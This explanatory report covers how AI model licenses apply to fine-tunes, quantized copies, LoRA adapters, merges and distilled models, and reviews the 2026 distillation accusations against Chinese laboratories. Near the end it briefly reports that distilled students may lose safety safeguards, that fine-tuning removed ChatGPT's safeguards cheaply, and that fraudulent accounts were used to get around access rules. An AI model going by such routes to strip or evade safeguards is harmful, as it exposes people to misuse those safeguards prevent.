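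It is also debatable whether a missing label breaks the model's license. Jewitt and colleagues identified software that loads a model by name. Such software may contain no weights, and its users may download the model from Hugging Face under the original license. They also note that an application's code can have a different license if the model's terms come with it. The 35.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how many developers are in breach, but the two lower figures are no better, since they come from tables that largely leave out the licenses in question.

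Other rule tables give still higher numbers. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) flag a conflict whenever a downstream license is more permissive than the one upstream, and they found at least one in 52% of supply chains. Their rule flags even MIT software that uses an Apache 2.0 model, a combination that OSADL's rule would accept because neither license is copyleft. They reported 60 problems to the projects concerned, and developers had confirmed 11 by the time of writing.

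In *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied eight rules to 908,449 models and flagged 55.46% of them. One of the rules covers missing or inconsistent license information, and a model with no license label does not necessarily violate anything. They describe their results as indications of risk, not legal judgments.

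## Fine-tuning, adapters and merging: when weights are copied

Which license terms apply to a model built from another model depends largely on how much of the original model the new file contains.

| Operation | Copied from the parent | What is new | Who might own the new part | Do the usual license definitions cover the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights, slightly altered | The changes | The fine-tuner | Yes |
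| Quantization | All the weights, rounded | Almost nothing | Probably nobody | Yes |
| Adapter published alone | Usually no weights | A small set of weights | Whoever trained it | It depends on the license |
| Adapter folded into the base | All the weights, altered | The adapter's changes | Whoever trained the adapter | Yes |
| Merge | Every parent's weights, blended | The choice of parents and proportions | The person who merged them, if anyone | Yes |

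Any ownership listed in the fourth column exists only if weights can be copyrighted, which is doubtful. The last column shows what the license contract counts as a derivative, so it applies to people who accepted the license even if a court decides that nobody owns weights.

### Fine-tuned and quantized copies

Full fine-tuning starts with a complete copy of the parent model. Training then changes each weight a little, perhaps from 0.0213 to 0.0209, so the child has as many weights as the parent, with nearly the same values. License drafters clearly had this case in mind. BigScience's OpenRAIL-M counts "all modifications to the Model" as derivatives. The license for the image generator FLUX.1 [dev], reproduced in *Hyper-SD / LICENSE.md*, covers "any customized or fine-tuned version". Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) covers derivative works and any product, "including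 another AI model", that contains the Llama materials.

The fine-tuner may also own part of the resulting model. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.15 Copyright Interests* says that the owner of the original work keeps the copyright in whatever a derivative work took from it, while the person who made the derivative may own its original aspects. Meta's license similarly lets users own their modifications, subject to Meta's ownership of Llama.

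This division is easier to apply to a film of a novel, where a jury can tell which scenes the screenwriter invented, than to a fine-tuned model, where every weight is partly old and partly new. Subtracting the parent's weights from the fine-tuned model's isolates the new part exactly, but the result is billions of small differences that nobody chose individually. The fine-tuner's claim to copyright is therefore at least as doubtful as the original developer's. A fine-tuner can add license terms for their own changes but cannot waive the parent model's terms.

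One way to pass on a parent model's terms is to copy them. The *Bode Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers a fine-tune of Llama 2, repeats Meta's policy with Bode's name in place of Llama's. It also keeps Meta's sentence linking to "the most recent copy" on Meta's website. If that sentence has any legal effect, Meta could change the restrictions on Bode without asking Bode's developers.

Quantization adds even less than fine-tuning. It produces a less precise copy of the same model. A typical method divides the weights into small blocks and rounds each weight to one of sixteen levels, so that each takes four bits instead of sixteen. A model with 8 billion weights then shrinks from about 16 gigabytes to a little over 4. The uploader picks the method and the number of bits, and a program does the rest, as when someone saves a photograph at lower quality.

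Most licenses cover both copies and derivatives, so it usually makes no difference which one a quantized model is. One quantized Llama 2 on Hugging Face comes with Meta's license text in the same folder. The distinction does affect a few duties, such as OpenRAIL-M's requirement that anyone who modifies files mark them as changed. Under that license, a quantized model should probably have a note saying that its weights were rounded. The distinction matters most under a license that forbids sharing modified versions.

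### The Kurdish speech models

*Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (Asadpour, 2026) reviews a release where this became a practical problem. A research team had published three computer voices for Central Kurdish and the 35 hours of recorded speech behind them, all under CC BY-NC-ND 4.0, a Creative Commons license that forbids commercial use and the sharing of modified versions. These terms are unusually strict for a research release, and Asadpour traced them to two sources.

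The first was the pretrained weights. The team had fine-tuned each voice from F5-TTS, a speech model already trained on a large collection of Chinese and English, so about eleven hours of Kurdish audiobook recordings were enough. The F5-TTS code is under the MIT license, but the weights are for non-commercial use only, so a developer who checked only the code's license would have missed the restriction.

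The second source was the audiobook recordings. The ban on sharing modified versions came from the writers and narrators, who had given permission under CC BY-NC-ND.

The model card mentions neither source. It describes the voices as "based on the F5-TTS architecture", which sounds as if the team borrowed a design and trained its own weights. A model with the same design but entirely new weights would not have inherited any license terms from the F5-TTS weights.

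Asadpour argues that a model card should show who set each term, so that readers know whom to ask for further permission. Someone who wants to publish a corrected voice for free would need permission from the audiobook owners. Selling a screen reader would also require permission from the owners of F5-TTS, because both licenses prohibit commercial use. The third voice has the same ban on modified versions, but the audiobook permissions do not explain why, because the team trained it separately on studio recordings.

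It is also unclear whether the audiobook owners' terms had to extend to the models. If a trained voice is an adaptation of the recordings, the license alone did not allow the team to share it, so the team must have relied on a broader permission. Otherwise, the recordings could have stayed under the strict license while the voices had a looser one. Asadpour offers no legal opinion on what counts as a derivative here and notes that no court has decided the question.

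This uncertainty affects other researchers, who can retrain the models privately to check the results, or adapt a voice to another variety of Kurdish such as Badini, but may not be allowed to publish what they make. Even a small technical change can raise the question of what counts as a modification. The documentation for one web demo says that it runs the voices unmodified, but its code converts them to half precision (16 bits per weight). Most engineers would not call that a modification, but someone reading the license literally might.

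One of Asadpour's examples is less convincing. The released script replaces any unbroken run of nine or more digits with a placeholder and never restores the number. Asadpour writes that nobody outside the project can publish the two-line fix. But the error is in the script, so the weights don't need to change. Someone could write their own routine for long numbers and publish it separately, without copying anything from the release.

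### Adapters

An adapter applies the same idea to the weights, by storing a correction in a separate file.

In a LoRA, the correction for each layer comes from multiplying two thin grids of numbers. Suppose one layer of the base is a grid W of 4096 by 4096 weights, or 16.8 million. The adapter contains a grid B of 4096 by 16 and a grid A of 16 by 4096, and the 16 is called the *rank*. When someone uses the adapter, the layer behaves as if its weights were:

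W′ = W + s × B × A

Here s is a fixed scaling factor. B and A contain 65,536 numbers each, so the adapter adds 131,072 numbers, equal to 0.78% of the number of weights in the layer. Their product is a 4096 by 4096 matrix, so the adapter can change every weight in the layer.

In the standard method, A starts as random numbers and B as zeros, and training adjusts both while W stays fixed. The adapter contains no copied base weights, and people can publish it without the base. *κ-LoRA* (2026), which presents a method for choosing which parts of a model to adapt, releases only its adapters and states that each one inherits the license of its base, so an adapter trained on Llama 2 stays under Meta's license. Copyright law may not require this cautious position.

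#### Is an adapter a derivative on its own?

In *About LORA license*, Hugging Face user Andrewzhu100 put the opposing argument to the developer of FLUX.1 [dev]. The user thought that a LoRA adapter trained through an online service had nothing to do with FLUX "from copyright perspective" if the training neither changed the FLUX weights nor copied anything from them into the adapter.

The best legal support for this view is the Ninth Circuit's *Oracle Int'l Corp. v. Rimini St., Inc.* (2024). Rimini sold support for Oracle's business software and wrote thousands of files that worked only with it. The trial court held that these files were derivative works for that reason, even if they contained none of Oracle's code. The appeals court disagreed, holding that a derivative work must incorporate the original, literally or less directly, and that extending it is not enough.

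The court relied on an older case about the Game Genie, a device that fitted between a Nintendo cartridge and the console. It changed how a game played by blocking a byte of data coming from the game. It was useless without a Nintendo game, but it contained no part of one, so it was not a derivative work. An adapter is similar, since it changes what a base model does and is useless without that model, but contains none of the model's weights.

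The argument for treating an adapter as a derivative starts from a case about the video game Duke Nukem 3D. A company sold extra levels that contained none of the game's artwork and only referred to the artwork on the player's disk. The Ninth Circuit still held that the levels were derivative works, because they continued the game's story with its characters and mood. A base model's developer could similarly argue that an adapter takes something from the base even without containing its weights. The base influences every step of the adapter's training, and the adapter's weights are meaningful only in relation to the features the base has learned.

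That argument fits some adapters better than others. *LoRA-X* (2025) describes an adapter that only strengthens or weakens features the base model already has. People can move such an adapter to a related model without retraining it. A style learned on Stable Diffusion 1.5 also worked on a more efficient version, whereas an ordinary LoRA moved in a similar way did not reproduce the style. An adapter built from the base's own features arguably incorporates more of the base than one that started from random numbers.

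The case against treating an ordinary LoRA as a derivative work seems stronger. The Duke Nukem levels copied recognizable creative expression, such as plot and characters, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be in a grid of weights. But *Rimini* was about business software, and the appeals court sent the question back for the trial court to decide under the correct test, without ruling that Rimini's files were free of Oracle's copyright.

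#### What the licenses say about adapters

A license can avoid this debate by defining what counts as a derivative. One Stability AI license counts "low-rank adaptation models" as derivative works, whether they derive from a model or from its outputs. OpenRAIL-M does not name adapters, but it covers all modifications and "works based on the Model", and an adapter can naturally be read as a modification stored in a separate file. The FLUX license also covers any work based on the model, and that may well include Andrewzhu100's adapter.

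Meta's license is narrower, because "derivative works" there probably has only its copyright meaning. The license is also governed by California law and sends disputes to California courts, where the Ninth Circuit's reading is likely to be very influential. If an adapter is not a derivative work and contains no part of Llama, the duty to include Meta's agreement may not apply to it. But Meta's naming rule covers any distributed model that someone used Llama to create or train. If an adapter counts as "an AI model", it might therefore need Llama in its name even if it doesn't have to include the agreement.

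Creative Commons licenses depend even more on copyright, because they define adapted material as subject to copyright or similar rights. This could help the Kurdish linguists, because someone who adapted a voice to Badini could publish only the adapter and have users download the original voice from the research team. If the adapter is not an adaptation under copyright law, the ban on sharing modified versions would not cover it. This argument is reasonable, but asking the audiobook owners first would be safer.

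#### Joining an adapter to its base

The debate matters less once someone uses the adapter, because they also need the base model. On Hugging Face, people have to accept the license before they can download Llama 2 or the older Gemma models. A user who accepts Google's terms to get Gemma has to follow Google's restrictions with or without an adapter.

In *License incompatibility*, a post on Hugging Face, the user xixi126 objected that a developer had published an adapter for Stable Diffusion XL under MIT, although the base model's OpenRAIL++ license requires redistributors to pass on its use restrictions. If that license defines derivatives as broadly as OpenRAIL-M does, the complaint is probably right. But anyone who runs the adapter with Stable Diffusion XL is still bound by the base model's terms, and the main danger is that the MIT label will lead people to think otherwise.

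The software can keep the adapter and the base in separate files and add the correction each time the model runs, which leaves the base's weights unchanged. Or the user can calculate W′ once and save it, which *folds* the adapter into the base. The folded file contains altered versions of all 16.8 million weights in the layer, so for licensing purposes it is the same as a full fine-tune. Whoever publishes it has to pass on the base's license terms, whatever the adapter's own licensing status.

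A private user has fewer duties, since pass-through clauses apply only when someone shares the model or offers it as a service. Copyright might not restrict that user much either. American law lets the owner of a copy of a program make another copy if that is an essential step in using it. Heather Meeker's *9th Circuit Clarifies Derivative Works of Software* (2025) notes that the court in *Rimini* did not decide whether Oracle's customers own their copies or only license them, or whether Rimini could rely on this rule. If people own the models they download, and if a model counts as a program, the rule might let them load a base and an adapter into memory without the developer's permission. They would still have to keep any promises they made when they accepted the license.

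Keeping the files separate is also useful when the adapter is the restricted part. Suppose a company adds an adapter licensed only for non-commercial use to a base under Apache 2.0. If it later wants to sell the product, it can remove the adapter and use the base alone. If it had kept only the folded file, it would have to download the base again.

### How merging works

Merging can be a plain average, but a more general formula starts from the base and adds a share of what each parent changed:

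merged = base + λ₁ × (parent₁ − base) + λ₂ × (parent₂ − base) + …

The software applies this formula to each weight separately, and the person doing the merge chooses each λ. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.54 in the first parent and 0.47 in the second, and both λs are one half. The merged weight is 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.04 − 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.505, which is the average of the parents. Whenever the λs add up to 1, the base cancels out of the formula, but both parents still contain its weights.

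This kind of arithmetic needs models with the same architecture, meaning the same layers with the same dimensions, so that each number in one model has a matching number in the other. That is usually not enough, because two models that start training from different random numbers can learn the same feature in different places, and averaging them tends to ruin both. People therefore mostly merge fine-tunes of a single base model.

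The parents then also share the base's license, and combining two copies of the same terms creates no new conflict. Conflicts usually come from the terms each fine-tuner added, such as a ban on commercial use or a second list of forbidden uses.

Some merges appear to have more than one origin. Han and colleagues found 28,392 models with diverse ancestries, about 3.1% of those they studied. Some of these may have a single base, because a fine-tune whose page does not name its parent can be mistaken for a separate origin.

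### A worked merge

Suppose two developers fine-tune the same text-only Llama 3.2 model. One trains it on cooking forums and labels the result CC BY-NC 4.0. The other trains it on travel guides and labels the result OpenRAIL-M. A third person averages the weights of the two models to make a food tourism assistant and wants to publish it.

The first two developers could set terms only for what they had added. Meta grants each user a "non-transferable" license, so neither of them could replace it with a label of their own. The merged model therefore has three sets of terms:

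| Terms | Duties when publishing the merge | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 license, from the base | Include the agreement and a "Notice" file, display "Built with Llama", and begin the model's name with "Llama" | Everything in Meta's acceptable use policy |
| CC BY-NC 4.0, from the cooking model | Credit the developer, link to the license and mention the changes | Commercial use |
| OpenRAIL-M, from the travel model | Include the license, put its restrictions in an enforceable agreement, tell users about them, mark changed files and keep the existing notices | Its thirteen listed uses, including medical advice and undisclosed machine-written text |

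The third person can carry out all these duties at once, but would be wise to ask the cooking model's developer before adding OpenRAIL-M's restrictions, because Creative Commons limits the terms people may add. No single license label would describe the result. "Llama 3.2" leaves out the ban on commercial use, and "CC BY-NC" leaves out both lists of forbidden uses.

The merged model has fewer permitted uses than either parent. A tour company can't use it to sell trips, although the travel model's license alone would have allowed that. A volunteer group can't use it to draft letters for asylum applicants, because OpenRAIL-M forbids generating information for asylum processes. The cooking model's license had no such restriction, and combining recipes with travel guides doesn't make the model more dangerous for asylum applicants.

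If the travel model's developer released an update, OpenRAIL-M's clause about using the latest version might also oblige the third person to redo the merge.

How easily the third person could get the ban on commercial use lifted depends on where it came from. The cooking model's developer can waive the ban if it was the developer's own preference, but may be unable to if the owners of the forum posts required it, as with the audiobook terms in the Kurdish case.

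The third person could also remove the cooking model from the merge. Merging only adds changes to the base, so subtracting half of the cooking model's changes leaves the base plus half of the travel model's changes, apart from rounding errors. The resulting file contains nothing that came only from the cooking model, so the cooking model's license should no longer apply. Removal is harder if somebody has trained the merged model further, because that training built on the cooking model's changes, and subtraction cannot undo their influence on it.

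### Merges of merges

Real merges often have many more ancestors. Han and colleagues examined NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT-v0.1, whose Hugging Face page lists three parents. They followed the links upwards from those parents and found 19 ancestors. These included Meta's original Llama 3; Llama-3-Unholy-8B, which was under CC BY-NC 4.0; and Llama-3-Soliloquy-8B-v2, which was under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, a license that also requires people to release adaptations under the same terms.

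That last requirement is more serious than the ban on commercial use. Meta requires its own agreement and use policy to stay with the model, while the share-alike license does not let people add terms that limit its permissions. If both are read literally, nobody but the owner could publish an adaptation of Soliloquy and comply with both. The conflict began when Soliloquy's developer chose that label for a fine-tune of Llama 3. Every later merge inherited the conflict, though nothing in the three parents' names indicated it.

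It is also common for a model's page to show only part of its ancestry. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to fill in missing information about how models were made. They found that many merges that had looked like a single step were part of longer chains.

### Whether a tiny share still counts

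An ancestor's share can become very small over a long chain of merges. If three successive merges each combine three models equally, a model used in the first merge makes up one twenty-seventh of the final model, or about 4%. Someone could also give a parent a tiny share in a single merge, for example by weighting the cooking model at 1% and the travel model at 99%.

A model with a 1% share of a merge may have almost no effect on the saved weights. The weight in the earlier example is 0.54 in the cooking model and 0.47 in the travel model, so adding 1% of the cooking model moves it from 0.47 to 0.4707. But bfloat16, a common sixteen-bit format, stores numbers of this size in steps of about 0.002, so the software would usually round the result back to 0.47. A 1% share would change a stored weight only if the two models' values differed by at least a fifth of the weight's size. Fine-tuning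 usually changes most weights by much less than that, so most of the saved file would be identical to the travel model.

The licenses set no minimum for how much of a model must be reused before their terms apply. OpenRAIL-M covers "all modifications", Meta's license covers "any portion" of Llama, and the Freedom of Development Project's license for derivatives of Stable Diffusion defines modifying to include combining a model with another model. Read literally, these terms apply whether the licensed model contributes 1% of a merge or 50%.

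In *Rimini*, the Ninth Circuit repeated its rule that a work is derivative only if it substantially copies the original. A merged file that differs from the travel model in only a few scattered numbers would hardly count as a derivative of the cooking model. But both parents consist mostly of Llama's weights, so Meta's claim is equally strong whatever shares the third person chooses.

So the answer may depend on the person's role. Whoever did the merge had to download and use the cooking model, and merging it into a product for sale could itself be a commercial use. If they accepted its license, the model's small share of the merge doesn't release them from the terms. Someone who only downloads the result has made no promise to the cooking model's developer and has copied almost nothing of that developer's work, so a claim against them would probably fail. A 1% share adds so little that the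 simplest course for a cautious developer is to leave the cooking model out.

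## Distillation: when only outputs are copied

In distillation, a new model (the *student*) learns from text that the original model (the *teacher*) produced. A parent model's share of a merge can be as small as 1%, but a student may contain none of its teacher's weights. Even if a court ruled that copyright protects weights, the teacher's developer would have trouble showing that the student copied any.

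### How a student learns from a teacher

Suppose a developer wants a small model that answers questions as well as a large one. The developer collects several thousand questions, has the large model answer them, discards the bad answers and trains the small model on the rest. Training goes through each answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At every position the student assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's token more likely. It tries to reduce this quantity:

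loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gave that token. Suppose the teacher named Canberra as the capital of Australia. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.3, it adds 1.20 to the loss. After training raises the probability to 0.9, it adds only 0.11.

The student can be trained on the teacher's text alone. It can have a different architecture and start from random weights or a third developer's weights. If the teacher is open-weight, the student's developer can also train it to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, which provide more information than the chosen token alone. Closed services usually reveal few of these probabilities.

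Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes two other methods. A developer can have Anthropic's model, Claude, grade the student's own answers and use the grades in training, or have Claude write tasks for the student to train on. With either method, the training data might contain no answers written by Claude. Anthropic calls distillation in general legitimate and says laboratories routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

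A student model that contains none of the teacher's weights is probably not a derivative work under copyright law. McCabe argues that training data may influence a model's weights without the weights containing any of the data's expression, and that copyright requires more than influence. The same argument applies to the teacher's answers, since they are the student's training data. Someone who runs an open-weight teacher copies its weights into memory, so the teacher's developer might claim that this person exceeded the license. But that claim concerns the copy of the teacher, which a later user of the student doesn't have.

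### Terms that try to cover the student

Developers therefore rely mostly on contracts, whose terms vary widely. Henderson and Lemley collected many of the examples below, in versions from 2023 to 2025.

| Approach | Example | What the student's developer must do | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the student as a derivative | OpenRAIL-M and the older Gemma terms | Pass on the use restrictions | People whom misuse could harm |
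| Ban competing students | OpenAI, 2023: no using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | Avoid building a competitor | The teacher's developer |
| Ban students outside the model family | Llama 2: no using outputs "to improve any other large language model" | Train only Llama 2 and its derivatives | The teacher's developer |
| Require a name | Llama 3.1 and later | Begin the student's name with "Llama" | The teacher's brand |
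| Allow distillation | DeepSeek-R1, under MIT | Nothing, if the student contains none of R1's weights | Nobody in particular |

The bans on competing models are still in use. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, a Reuters report published by AsiaOne in November 2026, described OpenAI's terms as restricting the use of outputs to develop competing models, with exceptions. Anthropic similarly restricted the training of competing systems without its permission. DeepSeek, by contrast, releases R1 under the MIT license and expressly allows people to distill it.

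OpenRAIL-M lets anyone build a student model, even a direct competitor, as long as the license's use restrictions also apply to the student. A ban on competition, by contrast, blocks a harmless rival chatbot but may not cover a surveillance tool that doesn't compete with the developer's products. Google has used both approaches. Its February 2025 terms for the closed Gemini service prohibited developing models that compete with the service, while its terms for the older Gemma models allow student models that carry the use restrictions.

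Bans on competition are also more vulnerable to legal challenge. Besides the risk of preemption, Henderson and Lemley note that antitrust law or the doctrine of copyright misuse could make these bans unenforceable.

Meta's naming rule is harder to classify because it advertises Llama but also lets people see where a model came from. They often have no other way to find out. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose distillation in any standard way, so someone choosing a model cannot tell whether its refusals come from another system.

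What a ban covers depends on its exact wording. If the shop with the complaints classifier had used ChatGPT instead of Gemma, OpenAI's 2023 ban probably would not cover it, because the shop does not compete with OpenAI. Microsoft's terms of July 2024 prohibited using data from its AI services to improve "any other AI service", directly or indirectly, which might cover the classifier if the shop offered it as a service. Anthropic's consumer terms of May 2024 banned developing competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models", which could mean any model or only one that competes with Anthropic.

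### Who owns what the teacher writes

In the United States, a developer probably owns no copyright in its model's outputs. If it did, it could sue anyone who copied them for training, and the dispute would be over whether the copying was fair use.

The US Copyright Office's 2023 guidance gives the example of someone who asks an AI system for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The system determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure, so the poem has no human author and no copyright. The Office applied the same reasoning to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with AI-generated pictures. It registered the book as a compilation but refused protection for the individual images.

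Henderson and Lemley allow that a sufficiently creative prompt might give the user who wrote it a copyright that extends to the output. The AI company could at most have a license from that user. An output that repeats a page of a novel may also infringe the novelist's copyright, but the company doesn't own that right either.

Most companies don't claim to own the outputs. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 assign the user all of the company's rights in them, "if any". Anthropic's terms of May 2024 do the same, but only if the user complies with the rest of the agreement. Anthropic could therefore argue that it keeps its rights in the outputs when a distiller breaks the terms, but this would help only if it had any such rights in the first place.

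Someone who assembles a dataset of outputs may have a better copyright claim than the company whose model generated them. Choosing the best 5,000 answers out of 100,000 takes judgment, so the selection might be original enough to protect. The person who made the selection could then license the collection as a whole, though others could probably still copy individual answers.

### When the outputs become a dataset

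In March 2023, researchers at Stanford published Alpaca, a small model that produced text similar to ChatGPT's. They started with the weights of Meta's first Llama model and trained them on answers from OpenAI's system. Alpaca was subject to Meta's license because of its weights, and the researchers were subject to OpenAI's terms because they had used its service.

Other people soon published datasets of answers from OpenAI's models. GPT4All was released with data generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and WildChat contained logs of a million conversations with ChatGPT. Developers could then train on these answers without querying the models.

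Suppose a blogger asks a model 20,000 questions about gardening and uploads the answers as a dataset with no license text. A start-up that has never dealt with the model's developer then trains a gardening assistant on the dataset.

If the blogger used a model under OpenRAIL-M, the use restrictions may stop applying without anyone breaching the license. The pass-through clause applies to people who distribute the model or a derivative. The part of the definition of a derivative that covers distillation refers to "any other model", and a file of questions and answers is not a model. A licensor could argue that the dataset is a work "based on the Model", but BigScience claims no rights in outputs, which makes that argument harder to defend. The start-up's assistant probably does fit the definition if the aim was to perform like the original, but the start-up never accepted the license and has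 copied nothing that the licensor owns.

If the blogger used ChatGPT, the result is much the same. OpenAI's 2023 terms prohibited using outputs to develop a competitor, and the blogger hasn't developed one. The terms also banned collecting outputs automatically except through the API, so a blogger who used a script to collect outputs from the website would have broken that rule. Henderson and Lemley note that AI companies generally let users share outputs. They think even someone who runs queries on behalf of a company trying to copy the model would probably not be in breach.

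A developer can close part of this gap by restricting how people generate the data. Cohere's policy for its Aya Expanse models prohibits "generating synthetic data outputs for commercial purposes", so someone who made such a dataset to sell would breach the policy before anyone trained on it. The gardening blogger, who published the answers for fun, would probably still be safe.

Suing the blogger would achieve little in any case. The developer would struggle to prove losses from the copying of text it doesn't own, and the blogger could hardly pay them. The developer wants to stop the start-up, but it generally can't use contract law to do so.

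The start-up is safest if it has never agreed to OpenAI's terms. Few AI developers can say that, because so many companies use ChatGPT and anyone with an account has accepted the terms. The 2023 ban covered "output from the Services" and was not expressly limited to outputs that the user had generated. OpenAI could therefore argue that the start-up broke its own promise by training on the blogger's dataset, though a court might find that reading too broad. A ban on using the *service* to build a competitor, such as Midjourney's of February 2025, would not support this argument, because the start-up used only the dataset.

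The start-up may not know that a model wrote its data. Henderson and Lemley point out that people hired to write or label examples sometimes paste in a chatbot's answers without telling anyone. A company that pays for human writing could therefore distill ChatGPT by accident.

### The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

Together with R1, DeepSeek published six smaller models, which it made by fine-tuning two Llama models and four Qwen models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Each is therefore both a fine-tune of its base model and a distillation of R1. According to Chae and colleagues, each is subject to both the MIT license and the terms of its base model.

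| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the weights | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
| Teacher | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Terms that come with the weights | Meta's license and acceptable use policy | Apache 2.0 |
| Terms for DeepSeek's contribution | MIT | MIT |
| May an army plan an exercise with it? | No | Yes |

DeepSeek trained both the Llama and Qwen versions on R1's outputs, yet Meta's policy forbids uses of the Llama version that the Qwen version's licenses allow. A company that objects to Meta's policy can switch to the Qwen version and keep much of the reasoning ability that came from R1. Meta's restrictions therefore apply because DeepSeek built on Meta's weights, and have little to do with how dangerous R1's reasoning skills are.

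The MIT license and Meta's license do not conflict, because someone can both keep the MIT notice and follow Meta's terms. But a user who sees only "MIT" on the Llama version would miss Meta's use policy. The model's name also breaks Meta's license for Llama 3.1, if read literally. The license requires the name of a model built from Llama 3.1 to begin with "Llama", but DeepSeek's begins with "DeepSeek" and includes "Llama" only later.

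Suppose instead that a developer fine-tuned an MIT-licensed DeepSeek model on answers from Llama 4. The new model would contain no Meta weights, and Meta's use policy would probably not bind its later users. But the developer would still have promised Meta to begin the model's name with "Llama".

It is also disputed whether R1 was itself trained on another model's outputs. Early in 2025, similarities between its outputs and those of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 led to accusations of "IP theft", and a member of the US Federal Trade Commission said DeepSeek had competed unfairly. If DeepSeek did break OpenAI's terms, OpenAI would have a contract claim against DeepSeek, but probably none against someone who downloaded R1 or trained on its answers. This differs from the earlier example of a fine-tune wrongly labeled MIT, where the label could not give away rights in somebody else's weights, because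 R1 contains no OpenAI weights and OpenAI therefore probably has no such rights in it.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based these attributions on IP addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Anthropic says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

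DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the total, but that is not necessarily a small amount of training data. AsiaOne describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that improved a Qwen model with 10,750 examples built from about 5,000 of o1's answers. The researchers published this openly in a paper. Reuters found similar accounts in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

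Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers that ran networks of accounts. This complicates a contract claim, because the reseller, not the laboratory, may have accepted Anthropic's terms. The laboratory would then argue that it was an outsider to the contract, like the start-up with the gardening dataset. Its position would be weaker than the start-up's, though, because Anthropic alleges that the laboratory arranged the access to get around the rules.

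OpenAI had made similar claims about Chinese companies before Anthropic did, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about distillation that broke their terms. By October, Anthropic had attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

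Three US security agencies took up the accusations in a joint advisory on September 8 (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to its scale, to the extraction of restricted capabilities and to how the companies got access, which they say violated the American companies' terms of use.

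Parts of the advisory are less convincing than its summary. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and both American models came out after the middle of that year, so they could have contributed only to later versions, after the stated period. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under Apache 2.0. Anyone may download that model and run it privately, so distilling it did not require breaking the terms of OpenAI's online service.

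China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes spokesperson Mao Ning, who attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" and called on the US to stop making unfounded accusations.

Chinese officials had taken a different position in private talks in Chengdu in July, which Reuters reported in November. According to a US official, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no specific commitments. That offer may have little effect, since probably nobody owns a model's outputs under American law and a breach of contract is not theft.

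The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Anthropic counted how often the accused companies used Claude, but those counts don't measure how much the companies' models improved as a result.

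As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had gone to court to enforce its terms. The prominent disputes of 2026 included no distillation lawsuit either, although a company could have filed one quietly or gone to private arbitration. In February, Anthropic announced that it was responding with better detection, shared intelligence, stricter account checks and technical countermeasures. The agencies recommended similar steps, including subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers.

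### Whether AI companies can object to being copied

Many people find these complaints hypocritical. AI companies trained their models on text and pictures by millions of people, usually without asking, and now want to stop others from training on the models' outputs. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion in a settlement. Henderson and Lemley make the same criticism of the whole industry and add that the bans discourage legitimate research.

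The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* is only a partial parallel, because the judge had already accepted the training as fair use and the surviving claims concerned pirated copies. A company can also argue that its users agreed to a contract, while most authors whose work it used had no contract with it. But many websites prohibit scraping in their terms too, so this argument doesn't cover everything the companies collected.

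In its statement, Anthropic argues that illicit distillation is dangerous because a student model is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Military and intelligence services could then use the student, and so could anyone else if its developer published the weights. Anthropic adds that distillation weakens American export controls, which are meant to preserve a lead over Chinese laboratories. The statement does not address the comparison with authors.

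The concern about safeguards is reasonable, although safeguards are fragile even without distillation. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service removed ChatGPT's safeguards for less than a dollar. OpenAI can close the account of a customer who does that, but it cannot switch off a separate model that someone has trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

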